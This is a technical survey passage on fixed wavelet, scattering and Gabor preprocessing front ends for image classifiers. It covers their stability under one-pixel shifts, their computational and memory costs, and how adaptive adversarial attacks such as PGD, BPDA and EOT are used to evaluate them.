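# Fixed Preprocessing Defences in Image Classifiers: Shift Robustness, Cost and Adaptive Attacks

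## Classifiers, fixed front ends and attackers

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose internal numbers (the weights) come from training on labelled pictures. A fixed preprocessing defence transforms every picture before it reaches the network. Engineers design this transform by hand and never train it. They hope the label will then stay the same when the picture changes in ways a human viewer would hardly notice.

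The system is h(x) = g(T(x)), where x is the picture as a list of pixel values, T is the fixed transform, or front end, and g is the trained network, or back end. The network returns a score for every class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Training fits g to the output of T and leaves T unchanged.

The transforms are of several kinds. Wavelet filters split a picture into sub-bands, each holding the detail at one scale and orientation. These filters are defined by a formula, as *Bayesian Scattering* (2026) stresses for the scattering transform, which filters the picture, takes magnitudes, filters again and finally averages. Gabor filters are small striped patches, each a wave multiplied by a bell curve. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) tests VOneBlock, a bank of Gabor filters whose settings follow recordings from the visual cortex of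 macaques. Other front ends try to clean the picture. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) replaces some pixels with nearby ones and then applies wavelet denoising, and it compares this method with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail by rounding. *RAIN* (2020) shrinks the picture by a random factor, shifts it slightly and enlarges it again. A front end that uses randomness in this way still counts as fixed, because "fixed" means only that it is not trained.

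*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three common approaches to defending against attackers: training the network on altered images, detecting and rejecting altered images, and "purifying" the input before classification. The cleaning transforms belong to the last group. A plain wavelet front end fits this group less well, because it may remove nothing and only rearrange the picture into sub-bands.

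### Two ways to lose a label

Convolution slides a small filter across the picture and records, at each position, a weighted sum of the pixels under it. Stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between positions, so a stride of two keeps half of the results in each direction. With a stride of one, convolution is shift-equivariant, meaning that if the picture moves by a pixel, the output also moves by a pixel and, away from the borders, is otherwise unchanged. A larger stride breaks this property. For example, keeping every second value in a row of pixels that reads 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 gives all zeros, but if the row moves by one pixel, it gives all ones.

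This is an extreme case of aliasing, in which detail too fine for the coarser grid appears as a false coarse pattern. Following earlier work by Azulay and Weiss, *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) attributes the unstable labels of convolutional networks to aliasing and to strided convolution and pooling, which sample different points of a picture after it moves.

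The failure is common enough to matter even without an attacker. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, cropped a window of 224 by 224 pixels from a slightly larger photograph and moved the window by one pixel, much as if the camera had turned slightly. The label stayed the same under every such move for 86.45% of pictures with ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, and for 93.45% with DINOv2, a much newer and larger model of a different design. At least one one-pixel move therefore changed the label for roughly one picture in seven with ResNet50 and one in fifteen with DINOv2.

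The other failure needs an adversary, who computes a pattern δ and adds it to the image x so that h(x + δ) is a wrong label but x + δ still looks like x. The altered image x + δ is called an adversarial example.

The changes produced by a one-pixel shift barely overlap with those allowed to an adversary. Where a black region meets a white one, a one-pixel shift can take a pixel from 0 to 255, the largest change possible, while an adversary under the usual rules may change that pixel by at most 8. There are only eight one-pixel shifts, counting diagonals, so a tester can try them all. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each may move by up to 8 whole levels either way, there are 17 to the power of 3,072 candidates. That is too many to try, so adversarial testing needs a search method, which makes its results much easier to get wrong.

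Much of the hope that one transform could help with both shifts and adversarial attacks rests on aliasing as a shared cause. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) placed a blurring filter before each subsampling step and found steadier labels under shifts, higher accuracy and better stability to image corruptions. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) cites measurements in which adversarially robust networks show less aliasing in their downsampling layers than ordinary ones. In *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) proposed that adversarial perturbations exist partly because networks alias, and reported that untrained structural changes that reduce aliasing make classifiers more robust.

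A second argument concerns frequency. *WaveCNet* (2021) builds wavelet filters into the network and assumes that adversarial noise is mostly fine-grained, so discarding the finest sub-bands should remove it without special training. The scattering transform is also mathematically appealing because it is shift-equivariant before its final averaging, and it is stable to additive noise and small deformations.

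These arguments are weaker for adversarial robustness than they look. Noise may not stay fine-grained if an attacker has a reason to make it coarse. Stability bounds how much T(x) changes when x changes, but not how much g(T(x)) changes as a result. The identity transform, T(x) = x, is stable in this sense but provides no defence. Su and Kempe's results support this point. Their scattering front end, with no added noise and a small convolutional network behind it, correctly labelled 76.44% of clean test pictures and 0.01% of attacked ones.

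The two goals can conflict. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) proved that shift invariance, where moving the input does not change the output at all, produces adversarial examples in a simple two-image problem. They reported the same tendency in realistic networks. A gain in one kind of robustness is therefore no evidence of a gain in the other, so each needs to be measured separately.

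### Budgets and the PGD attack

An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with an image of a different class, so any test must limit the change. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation δ is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

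Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but programs usually rescale them to between 0 and 1, so ℓ∞ budgets are written as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 levels at once, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the models on the public leaderboard RobustBench, covers the budgets in general use: ℓ∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (collections of 32-by-32 photographs in 10 and 100 classes), ℓ∞ 4/255 on the larger pictures of ImageNet, and ℓ2 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

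An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change a single value by 127.5 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 2.3 levels each. Changing every value by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times that budget. A robustness figure is therefore close to meaningless without its norm and ε.

Real attackers need not keep to such limits and can put stickers on signs or rotate the picture. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a widely used guide to testing defences, that norm-bounded attacks match real threats poorly. They argue that testing against these attacks is still useful because a system that fails will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats too.

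Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to search inside a budget. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the network does worse on the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. It also needs the gradient of L, which records for each pixel value how fast the loss rises as that value rises. For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

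xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(h(xₜ), y) ) )

where α is the step size and Π clips every value back to within ε of the original picture (and to the legal range from 0 to 255).

With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that was 120 in the original can range from 112 to 128. If earlier steps have brought it to 127 and its gradient is 0.0004, the sign is +1 and the next step takes it to 129, which Π reduces to 128. If the gradient were negative, the pixel would go to 125. The step depends only on the gradient's sign, so a gradient of exactly zero leaves the pixel where it is. A front end that flattens its gradients to zero will therefore stall PGD even though adversarial images still exist, which is one form of gradient masking.

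For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker divides the whole gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and Π shrinks δ back to length ε whenever δ is longer than that. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used up to 20 steps of size 2 with ε = 8 on CIFAR-10. The testing tool *Auto-ART* (2026) uses the same budget and step size by default and runs 100 steps.

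Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. The measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, because a better search might find adversarial examples that this attack missed. Many papers use AutoAttack to make their results comparable. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, the gradient attack FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposes AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence, but it can still overestimate the robustness of defences that its attacks do not suit.

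Any front end has to compete with adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples generated throughout training. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as finding the weights that minimise the average of max L(h(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over every δ within the budget. PGD approximates the inner maximum. The method takes a lot of computation because each training step contains an attack, and it lowers accuracy on clean pictures. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey classifies 93.6% of clean pictures correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on clean pictures. A fixed front end is appealing because it might provide some of that protection without an attack in each training step.

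### What the attacker knows

PGD needs the gradient of the whole of h, and so it needs to know T as well as g. How much an attacker knows is a separate assumption from how much the attacker may change. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks into white-box, grey-box and black-box. For a system with a front end, the cases that matter are these:

- The attacker has the weights of g and the filters of T. This is the white-box case, and PGD runs directly on the full system.
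- The attacker has one half and lacks the other. Someone who knows the filters but not the weights can train a substitute network behind the same filters, attack that, and try the results on the real system. This is a grey-box attack.
- The attacker can only submit pictures and read the scores. Trial and error then takes the place of the gradient: change something, and keep the change if the score of the true class falls.
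- The attacker sees labels alone. Each query now reveals only whether the label has flipped, so the search usually takes many more of them.

The last two are black-box attacks, and they are the most practical ones against a service on the internet. Security researchers have nevertheless long held that a defender should assume the enemy knows the design, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret, as cryptographers do with keys, provided that the secret is easy to replace and that nobody can extract it by querying the system. A filter bank is hard to replace because the back end is trained on the output of one particular T, so new filters generally require retraining. Many of the filters are also in textbooks and public code. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the attacker in any convincing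 test should at least know the architecture and the training algorithm and be able to query the model.

*Pixel Deflection* justified its wavelet denoising partly by noting that attacks ignore the frequency content of the image. This was true of attacks at the time, none of which had to overcome wavelet denoising. *RAIN* describes preprocessing defences as blocking the gradient from the prediction to the input. But an attacker who knows the preprocessing T can get around this, for instance by replacing a step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation on the backward pass (BPDA), or by averaging the gradient over many random draws (EOT).

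An adaptive attack is designed for the specific defence it targets. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), although nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. One of their rules is to attack the entire system, especially the preprocessing. By 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues had counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

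Designing such an attack used to take a specialist. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that an ensemble of AI agents, built on 2025 models, broke 37% of the real-world defences in its collection without human help. Models have improved a great deal since then, so it is unwise for a defender to rely on attackers lacking skill.

Anyone who builds a fixed front end T therefore has three questions to answer. How much more stable does T make the label when the image shifts? How much computation and memory does T require, and how much does it reduce clean accuracy? How much robust accuracy remains against an attack designed with knowledge of T?

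## Building a wavelet front end that tolerates shifts, and counting its cost

A wavelet transform splits a signal into a smooth part and a detail part, then splits the smooth part again, for as many levels as the designer chooses. Each split uses two short filters. The low-pass filter averages neighbouring samples, and the high-pass filter takes differences between them. The Haar filters are the shortest such pair. For two neighbouring samples p and q they give

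a = (p + q)/√2 and d = (p − q)/√2

where a is the smooth coefficient and d the detail coefficient. The step is reversible, because p = (a + d)/√2 and q = (a − d)/√2.

The standard wavelet transform, called the decimated transform, takes the samples in separate pairs: the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Eight samples become four smooth and four detail coefficients, so the output has as many numbers as the input. Pairing them this way also makes the coefficients unstable when the input shifts.

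### Where decimation goes wrong

In the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, every pair holds two equal samples, so every detail coefficient is zero. If the signal shifts one sample to the right and the last sample wraps around to the front, it becomes 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. Every pair now holds two different samples, so every detail coefficient is plus or minus 0.71.

| | Original signal | Moved by one sample |
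|---|---|---|
| Samples | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Decimated detail, level 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.71, −0.71, 0.71, −0.71 |
| Decimated detail, level 2 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Undecimated detail, level 1 | 0, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 0, −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 0.71, 0, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 0, −0.71, 0 |
| Undecimated detail, level 2 | −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 |

The second level repeats the step on the smooth coefficients, and its detail coefficients change the other way, from −1, −1 to 0, 0. The stripes are the same width, but their detail now appears at the finer scale instead of the coarser one. A back end trained on these coefficients would receive two very different inputs for one pattern. In the undecimated rows, which use the same filters at every position, the coefficients move but keep their values.

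For pictures the transform filters along the rows and then along the columns. Aflalo, Finder and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Wavelet Convolutions via I/O-Aware Reformulation*, write the Haar case for a block of four pixels, with a and b above c and d:

- LL = ½(a + b + c + d), the smooth part
- LH = ½(a + b − c − d), which responds to horizontal edges
- HL = ½(a − b + c − d), which responds to vertical edges
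- HH = ½(a − b − c + d), which responds to diagonal detail

A block with 10, 10 in its top row and 2, 2 in its bottom row gives LL = 12, LH = 8 and zero for the other two coefficients. If the picture moves by one row, the edge falls between two blocks. Each block is then flat, so LH is zero on both sides of the edge, and the edge no longer appears in the first level's detail.

Each of the four sub-bands has a quarter of the picture's pixels, and the next level splits LL in the same way. More levels make the shift problem worse. Ruipérez-Campillo, Laguna and colleagues (2026), in *Cyclostationary Phase Conditioning for Medical Time Series Diffusion*, note that a decimated transform with J levels is equivariant only for shifts that are multiples of 2 to the power J. With three levels, the shift must be a multiple of eight pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is true of only one whole-pixel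 offset in 64.

### Keeping every sample

The undecimated wavelet transform filters at every position and drops nothing. It also goes by the names "stationary" and "à trous", French for "with holes". Mines Paris' *Algorithme à trous* describes it as the usual filter bank without the subsampling, and the holes are zeros between the filter's coefficients. For a picture, the procedure is:

1. Start with one colour channel as the current low-pass image.
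2. At level j, insert 2^(j−1) − 1 zeros between neighbouring coefficients of both filters. That means no zeros at level 1, one at level 2 and three at level 3.
3. Slide both filters along every row of the current low-pass image, then slide both down every column of each result. This gives four images of the original size.
4. Keep the three images that passed through at least one high-pass filter. They are the sub-bands of level j. The fourth becomes the current low-pass image for the next level.
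5. After the last level, keep the final low-pass image as well. Repeat for the other colour channels and stack all the images as the channels of one array.

In the decimated transform, neighbours at level 2 lie two samples apart in the original signal because level 1 dropped every second value. The undecimated transform keeps those values, so its filter needs the zeros to skip them and use the same positions. Every decimated coefficient therefore also appears in the undecimated output. In the table, the decimated row for level 1 is the undecimated row with every second entry removed.

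Shift equivariance takes two lines to prove. Write S for a shift by τ samples, so that (Sx)[n] = x[n − τ], and let f be any filter:

(f ∗ Sx)[n] = Σₖ f[k] x[n − k − τ] = (f ∗ x)[n − τ], so filtering and shifting can change places.

Every sub-band is x after a chain of such filterings, so W(Sx) = S W(x) for the whole transform W.

Decimation breaks shift equivariance. Keeping every second value turns y[n] into y[2n]. If the input shifts by τ samples, the result is y[2n − τ], which is a shifted copy of y[2n] only when τ is even.

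The proof assumes that the signal wraps around at its ends. A real camera shift brings in new pixels at one border and loses others, so coefficients near the border also change. The affected strip widens with each level because the filters get longer. With filters of eight coefficients, a level-3 coefficient depends on 50 pixels along each axis, compared with eight for Haar.

With the Haar filters above, a flat region of value 100 grows to 200 after one two-dimensional level and 800 after three. Dividing each filter by √2 stops this growth. For Haar and other orthogonal wavelets, it also makes the squared sub-band values sum to the same total as the squared pixel values.

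An isotropic version of the undecimated transform produces one detail image per level instead of three, but it treats all directions alike and so loses orientation. *The Undecimated Wavelet Decomposition and its Reconstruction* (Starck, Fadili and Murtagh, 2007) relates it to the standard version. The isotropic transform blurs the picture with wider and wider filters and keeps the differences between successive blurs, plus the last blur. Adding these images together returns the original picture. The shift proof applies to this transform unchanged.

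An equivariant front end does not make the label stable, because many back ends begin with a convolution of stride two. A plain wavelet transform and this first convolution are both linear, so together they equal a single convolution of stride two with a wider filter, which an ordinary network could also have learned. The undecimated transform avoids aliasing in the front end but does not reduce it in the back end. To benefit from the transform, the back end has to blur before it subsamples, or the front end has to include a non-linear step that makes subsampling safer, as the dual-tree and scattering transforms do.

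### The dual-tree complex transform

The undecimated detail coefficients in the table form a sampled wave that repeats 0, −0.71, 0, 0.71. Decimation keeps every second value, which gave the wave's zeros before the shift and its peaks and troughs after it. Suppose a second filter responds to the same wave a quarter of a cycle out of step, giving −0.71, 0, 0.71, 0. The square root of the sum of the two squares is then 0.71 at every position, so decimating these magnitudes gives the same result whether or not the signal has shifted.

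The dual-tree complex wavelet transform applies this idea to whole filter banks. *Analysis and Comparison of Different Wavelet Transform Methods* (2020) credits it to Kingsbury, who wanted to fix the ordinary transform's sensitivity to shifts and its poor ability to distinguish directions. *The Near Shift-Invariance of the Dual-Tree Complex Wavelet Transform Revisited* (2013) describes it as two ordinary decimated transforms run side by side. Their filters form an approximate Hilbert pair, meaning that shifting every frequency component of one wavelet by a quarter of a cycle nearly gives the other. One transform supplies the real part of each coefficient and the other supplies the imaginary part.

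The two-dimensional dual-tree transform uses four trees, and *Gradient-based Filter Design for the Dual-tree Wavelet Transform* (2018) counts twelve detail bands per level. These bands combine into six complex sub-bands, each for one direction. The ordinary transform has three detail bands, and its diagonal band mixes the two diagonal directions.

The main argument for the dual tree, which Selesnick, Baraniuk and Kingsbury stress in *The Dual-Tree Complex Wavelet Transform*, is that it is nearly shift-invariant at a much lower redundancy than the undecimated transform. Its output is 2^d times as large as a d-dimensional input, whatever the number of levels. For an image, the output is therefore four times as large as the input, and the transform takes about four times as much arithmetic as the decimated transform.

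The transform is only nearly stable under shifts, because a real picture is a sum of many waves and short filters cannot stay a quarter-cycle apart for all of them. *4D Dual-Tree Complex Wavelets for Time-Dependent Data* (2021) reports that optimally small shift errors have been formally proved for one class, modulated wavelets, while the evidence for other filters is numerical. Only the magnitudes have this stability. The real and imaginary parts still oscillate as the picture moves, so a back end that receives them separately gains much less. A real-valued version with two trees and twofold redundancy needs less computation but lacks the stability, which *Gradient-based Filter Design* names as its drawback.

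Taking magnitudes replaces the two numbers in each complex coefficient with one, so a three-level dual tree that outputs magnitudes and low-pass images produces only about 2.03 values per input value. This discards the phase, which encodes where an edge lies within a coefficient's neighbourhood. A classifier may or may not need that information.

Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022), in *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets*, put dual-tree filters into the first layer of standard classifiers. Of the 64 first-layer channels, 32 in AlexNet and 24 in ResNet-34 used wavelet filters, and training set the rest as usual. In the wavelet channels, a magnitude replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window. The error rate on clean ImageNet images fell slightly, from 44.9% to 44.3% with AlexNet and from 27.4% to 27.2% with ResNet-34. The design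 combines fixed and learned parts, since training also chose which wavelet fed which channel.

### The scattering transform

Scattering goes a step further and averages the magnitudes. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, built it as a cascade of wavelet filtering, modulus (the magnitude of a complex number) and averaging, and obtained the best results of the time on handwritten digits and textures. Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018), in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, define three orders of output. Let φ be a blur about 2^J pixels wide and ψ a complex wavelet at one scale and orientation:

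- Order 0 is x ∗ φ, a blurred copy of the picture.
- Order 1 is |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ φ, the average strength of detail at one scale and orientation.
- Order 2 is ||x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂| ∗ φ, which recovers some of the variation in that strength that the averaging removed.

The modulus has to come before the average. In the running example, the detail coefficients 0, −0.71, 0, 0.71 average to zero, as would those of any other wave, so the average is stable but useless. The coefficients' magnitudes have a positive average that depends on how strong the detail is.

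The blur removes fast changes, so the transform can keep only one value in every 2^J along each axis. The result is approximately invariant to shifts smaller than 2^J pixels. Order 2 uses only pairs in which the second wavelet is coarser than the first, because the other pairs carry almost no energy. The transform stops at order 2 because higher orders also carry almost no energy.

With A orientations, a colour picture produces 3(1 + JA + ½J(J − 1)A²) channels. For J = 2 and A = 8 that is 3 × (1 + 16 + 64) = 243 channels, each with a quarter of the picture's width and height.

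Scattering is proven to be stable under small deformations, but Sundaramoorthi and Wang observe in *Translation Insensitive CNNs* (2019) that the proofs treat the picture as continuous and do not analyse subsampling. This matters in practice because fast implementations also subsample between stages. Oyallon and colleagues acknowledge that this causes some aliasing with the Morlet wavelets they use.

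Building scattering on the undecimated transform can avoid all subsampling, but it produces many more coefficients. *The Maximal Overlap Discrete Wavelet Scattering Transform* (2025) takes this approach for one-dimensional signals. By its formula, a signal of 1,024 samples with two orders and no subsampling gives up to 1,024 × (1 + 10 + 100) = 113,664 coefficients, 111 times the input. Keeping one value in 32 reduces this to 3,552. For a colour picture with J = 2 and A = 8, keeping every position would multiply the data by 81.

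Averaging discards position, which can reduce accuracy. But on ImageNet, Oyallon and colleagues reached accuracy similar to ResNet-18's with a scattering front end followed by a shortened ResNet. Their hybrids also did better than fully trained networks on small training sets. Fixed filters help most when data is scarce, because they leave fewer parameters to learn.

### Values and multiplications

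The undecimated transform with J levels turns each colour channel into 3J + 1 full-size sub-bands. At J = 3, a 224 by 224 picture with three colour channels grows from 150,528 values to 1,505,280, spread over 30 channels. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these values take up 6.0 megabytes per picture instead of 0.6, and about 1.5 gigabytes for a training batch of 256.

The transform itself takes little computation. Let L be the number of coefficients in each filter. At one undecimated level, applying two filters along the rows takes 2L multiplications per pixel, and applying two filters down the columns of both results takes another 4L, for a total of 6L. The decimated version computes only the values it keeps. It computes half as many values along the rows, which takes L multiplications per pixel, and four quarter-size results down the columns, which takes another L, for a total of 2L.

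The difference grows with depth because the decimated picture shrinks fourfold at each level, while the undecimated one stays the same size. Over three levels, the undecimated transform takes 18L multiplications per value and the decimated one about 2.6L, a ratio of nearly seven. The inserted zeros add no multiplications because a program can skip them. For the 224-pixel colour picture and filters of eight coefficients, the totals are 21.7 million and 3.2 million. With Haar filters, the undecimated transform takes 5.4 million by the same formula, and fewer in practice, since these filters need only additions, subtractions and one fixed scaling.

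The choice of wavelet affects this total. *Is Haar Enough?* (2026) notes that computation per level rises roughly in proportion to filter length, but that longer filters may approximate the signal well enough to need fewer levels. That study concerns decimated layers inside a network. Removing a level saves more in an undecimated front end, because each level also adds three sub-bands per colour. Going from three levels to one cuts the output from ten times the size of the input to four times.

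Most of the added computation is in the layer that receives the sub-bands. A common first layer in ImageNet classifiers has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and a stride of two, so it produces 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 values. With three input channels, each value takes 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 multiplications, for a total of 118 million. With 30 input channels, each value takes 1,470, for a total of 1.18 billion. The increase of 1.06 billion is about fifty times the number of multiplications in the transform with eight-coefficient filters. For comparison, the whole of ResNet-50 takes about four billion multiplications per picture.

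There are several ways to shrink this bill:

- **Use smaller filters.** The coarse sub-bands already summarise a wide area, so 3 by 3 filters may be enough. They bring the layer down to 217 million multiplications.
- **Mix the channels first.** A trained 1-by-1 convolution combines the 30 values at each pixel without looking at neighbours, so it preserves shift equivariance. Reducing 30 channels to eight costs 12 million multiplications, and the 7 by 7 layer then costs 315 million.
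- **Merge the two linear steps after training.** With three Haar levels, the transform and the 7 by 7 filters combine into filters of 14 by 14 pixels on the original three channels. Away from the borders the output is identical, and the cost is 472 million. With eight-coefficient wavelets the merged filters would be 56 pixels wide and cost far more than they save.

The first two change what the network can learn, so their effect on accuracy needs measuring. The third is impossible when there is a modulus between the filters and the layer.

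On CIFAR-10's small images, the number of multiplications differs by a factor of more than a hundred across the front ends. VOneBlock, the bank of Gabor filters that Su and Kempe tested, needs by far the most. The last column counts the multiplications in a 3 by 3 convolutional layer with 64 filters and a stride of one.

| Front end | Output for a 32×32 colour picture | Values | Growth | Next layer (millions) |
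|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3×32×32 | 3,072 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Decimated wavelet | Several sizes | 3,072 | 1 | Depends on layout |
| Isotropic undecimated, J = 3 | 12×32×32 | 12,288 | 4 | 7.1 |
| Dual-tree complex | Several sizes | 12,288 | 4 | Depends on layout |
| Scattering, J = 2, 8 orientations | 243×8×8 | 15,552 | 5.1 | 9.0 |
| Undecimated wavelet, J = 3 | 30×32×32 | 30,720 | 10 | 17.7 |
| VOneBlock | 512×32×32 | 524,288 | 171 | 302 |

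Scattering has eight times as many channels as the undecimated transform, but the next layer still needs less computation because it works at 64 positions instead of 1,024. All later layers need less computation too. The growth factor also falls as J rises, to 3.4 at J = 3, although a coarser grid preserves less information about position.

The entries marked "several sizes" need extra engineering work. A three-level dual tree produces sub-bands of three different sizes, but an ordinary convolution needs all its channels on one grid. The designer has to enlarge the coarse bands, feed them in at later layers, or fold neighbouring positions into extra channels. Undecimated sub-bands line up pixel for pixel and can go straight into a standard network, which Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues list as an advantage.

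### Time and memory in practice

The number of multiplications predicts running time poorly when a program spends most of its time moving data. Aflalo and colleagues studied a wavelet layer that replaces a 7 by 7 depthwise convolution, in which each channel has its own filter. The layer applies a decimated Haar transform, filters the sub-bands and inverts the transform. For an input of N values, it performs between 58N and 69N multiply-and-add steps, against 49N for the convolution. In 32-bit arithmetic, though, its standard implementation took 3.8 to 5.3 times as long as the convolution.

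The reason was memory traffic. Each small step wrote its result to the graphics card's main memory, and the next step read it back, so one pass moved roughly 18 to 21 times the input's size. The layer did about 1.6 arithmetic operations per byte moved, on a card that needs about 50 to use its arithmetic units fully. Aflalo and colleagues then rewrote the same mathematics so that intermediate results stayed on the chip. Training ran about four times faster in 32-bit arithmetic, which was also faster than with the convolution the layer replaces, and peak memory roughly halved.

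An undecimated front end is more exposed to this problem because its later levels never shrink. If each level reads one low-pass image and writes four, three levels move 15 times the input, or 9 megabytes for a 224-pixel colour picture. At the peak speeds of the card that Aflalo and colleagues used, moving that data takes about 12 microseconds, and the arithmetic for eight-coefficient filters takes about one. The enlarged 7 by 7 layer needs about 61 microseconds, up from six. The transform therefore accounts for 2% of the added multiplications and, on this idealised estimate, about a sixth of the added time.

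Direct timings of undecimated against decimated transforms are rare in classification, but one comparison exists in computer graphics. In *Wavelet-Space Representations for Neural Super-Resolution in Rendering Pipelines*, Poudel, Aryal and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the sub-bands of an enlarged video frame. With one level, a 1920 by 1080 output and a laptop graphics card, the decimated transform added about 5 milliseconds per frame and the undecimated one about 18, with a total of around 141 milliseconds. This 3.6-fold difference is close to the threefold difference in multiplications at the first level. Because the network outputs sub-bands and the transform runs in reverse, the timings exclude the time a first layer would need to process ten times the data.

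The speed and memory use of scattering depend more on the software than on the formula. Oyallon and colleagues processed 128 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels at J = 2 in 0.03 seconds on a graphics card, compared with 2.5 seconds for older software on an ordinary processor. At 256 by 256 pixels, the batch took 0.71 seconds, or about 5.5 milliseconds per picture, and at J = 3 it took 1.52 seconds. Computing in the older order would have required at least 6 gigabytes for the intermediate results of 256 large pictures. Their version processes the branches of the cascade one at a time and reuses the same few buffers, which at least halves the memory.

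A fixed front end, unlike a trained one, does not change during training, so its output for each picture can be computed once and stored, as Oyallon and colleagues suggest. With undecimated sub-bands at J = 3, the outputs for ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures would take up about 7.7 terabytes. Storing them helps less when training uses random crops and flips, which produce new pictures each time, and does not help in adversarial training, because every attack step changes the pixels.

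### Blurring before subsampling

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* proposes a method that needs much less computation. It leaves the image unchanged and applies a small fixed blur before the network's own subsampling steps. A blur with weights ¼, ½, ¼ turns the alternating row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 into 0.5 throughout, so subsampling gives 0.5 whether or not the row has moved. The blur also makes the stripes indistinguishable from plain grey, so the added stability comes with a loss of fine detail.

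For max pooling, the modified network takes the maximum at every position, blurs, and only then drops samples. With 64 channels and a final grid of 56 by 56, a 3 by 3 blur requires 1.8 million multiplications, which is negligible beside the 1.06 billion that undecimated sub-bands add to the first layer. Blurring a strided convolution requires more computation because the convolution must first run at every position, which would take the standard 7 by 7 layer from 118 million to 472 million multiplications. According to Leterme and colleagues, the original implementation leaves the first convolution of ResNet without a blur for this reason.

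Sundaramoorthi and Wang found that blurring made ResNet-18 1.40 times slower and ResNet-50 1.19 times slower on the CIFAR-10 test set. Test error stayed within about one percentage point of the unmodified networks, and in one case it was lower. They also built a network of ResNet-18's depth with no subsampling, using smooth filters made from Gaussian curves. Its forward and backward pass used 120.5 megabytes, against 11.25 for ResNet-18, and it ran 157 times slower. Most of that slowdown came from the filters, since the same design with subsampling was already 23 times slower than ResNet-18. Removing the subsampling made it about seven times slower again, so extending the undecimated principle from the front end to a whole network is still impractical.

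Leterme and colleagues compared blurring with their dual-tree magnitudes, counting the cost per wavelet channel in the first layers relative to an unmodified network:

| Method | Computation, AlexNet | Computation, ResNet | Memory, AlexNet | Memory, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blur | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Adaptive blur | – | 2.1 | – | 2.0 |
| Dual-tree magnitude | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

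Adaptive blurring uses a small trained layer to choose a different blur for each part of the picture, so it can preserve detail where that is safe. Using the magnitude takes less computation than leaving the layer unchanged. The magnitude changes so little under shifts that the layer can double its stride and compute a quarter as many values, though each value takes twice as much computation. These savings apply only to the wavelet channels. The other channels and the deeper layers still subsample, so they need a blur to tolerate shifts.

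Methods with stronger guarantees than blurring tend to need more compute. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, compared two such methods on XCiT-Small, a transformer image classifier. The first, adaptive polyphase sampling, chooses which samples to keep based on the picture's content, so the sampling grid moves with the content. This gives exact invariance to whole-pixel shifts that wrap around at the borders. The second, the alias-free version, enlarges the data before each non-linear step and filters it afterwards, to suppress aliasing for shifts of a fraction of a pixel too. On eight graphics cards, training took 69 hours for the unmodified model, 98 with adaptive sampling and 487 for the alias-free version, while clean accuracy stayed between 81.3% and 82.0%. Michaeli and Soudry attribute the sevenfold increase mainly to resampling through Fourier transforms, which current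 graphics cards handle inefficiently.

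## Measuring robustness to small translations

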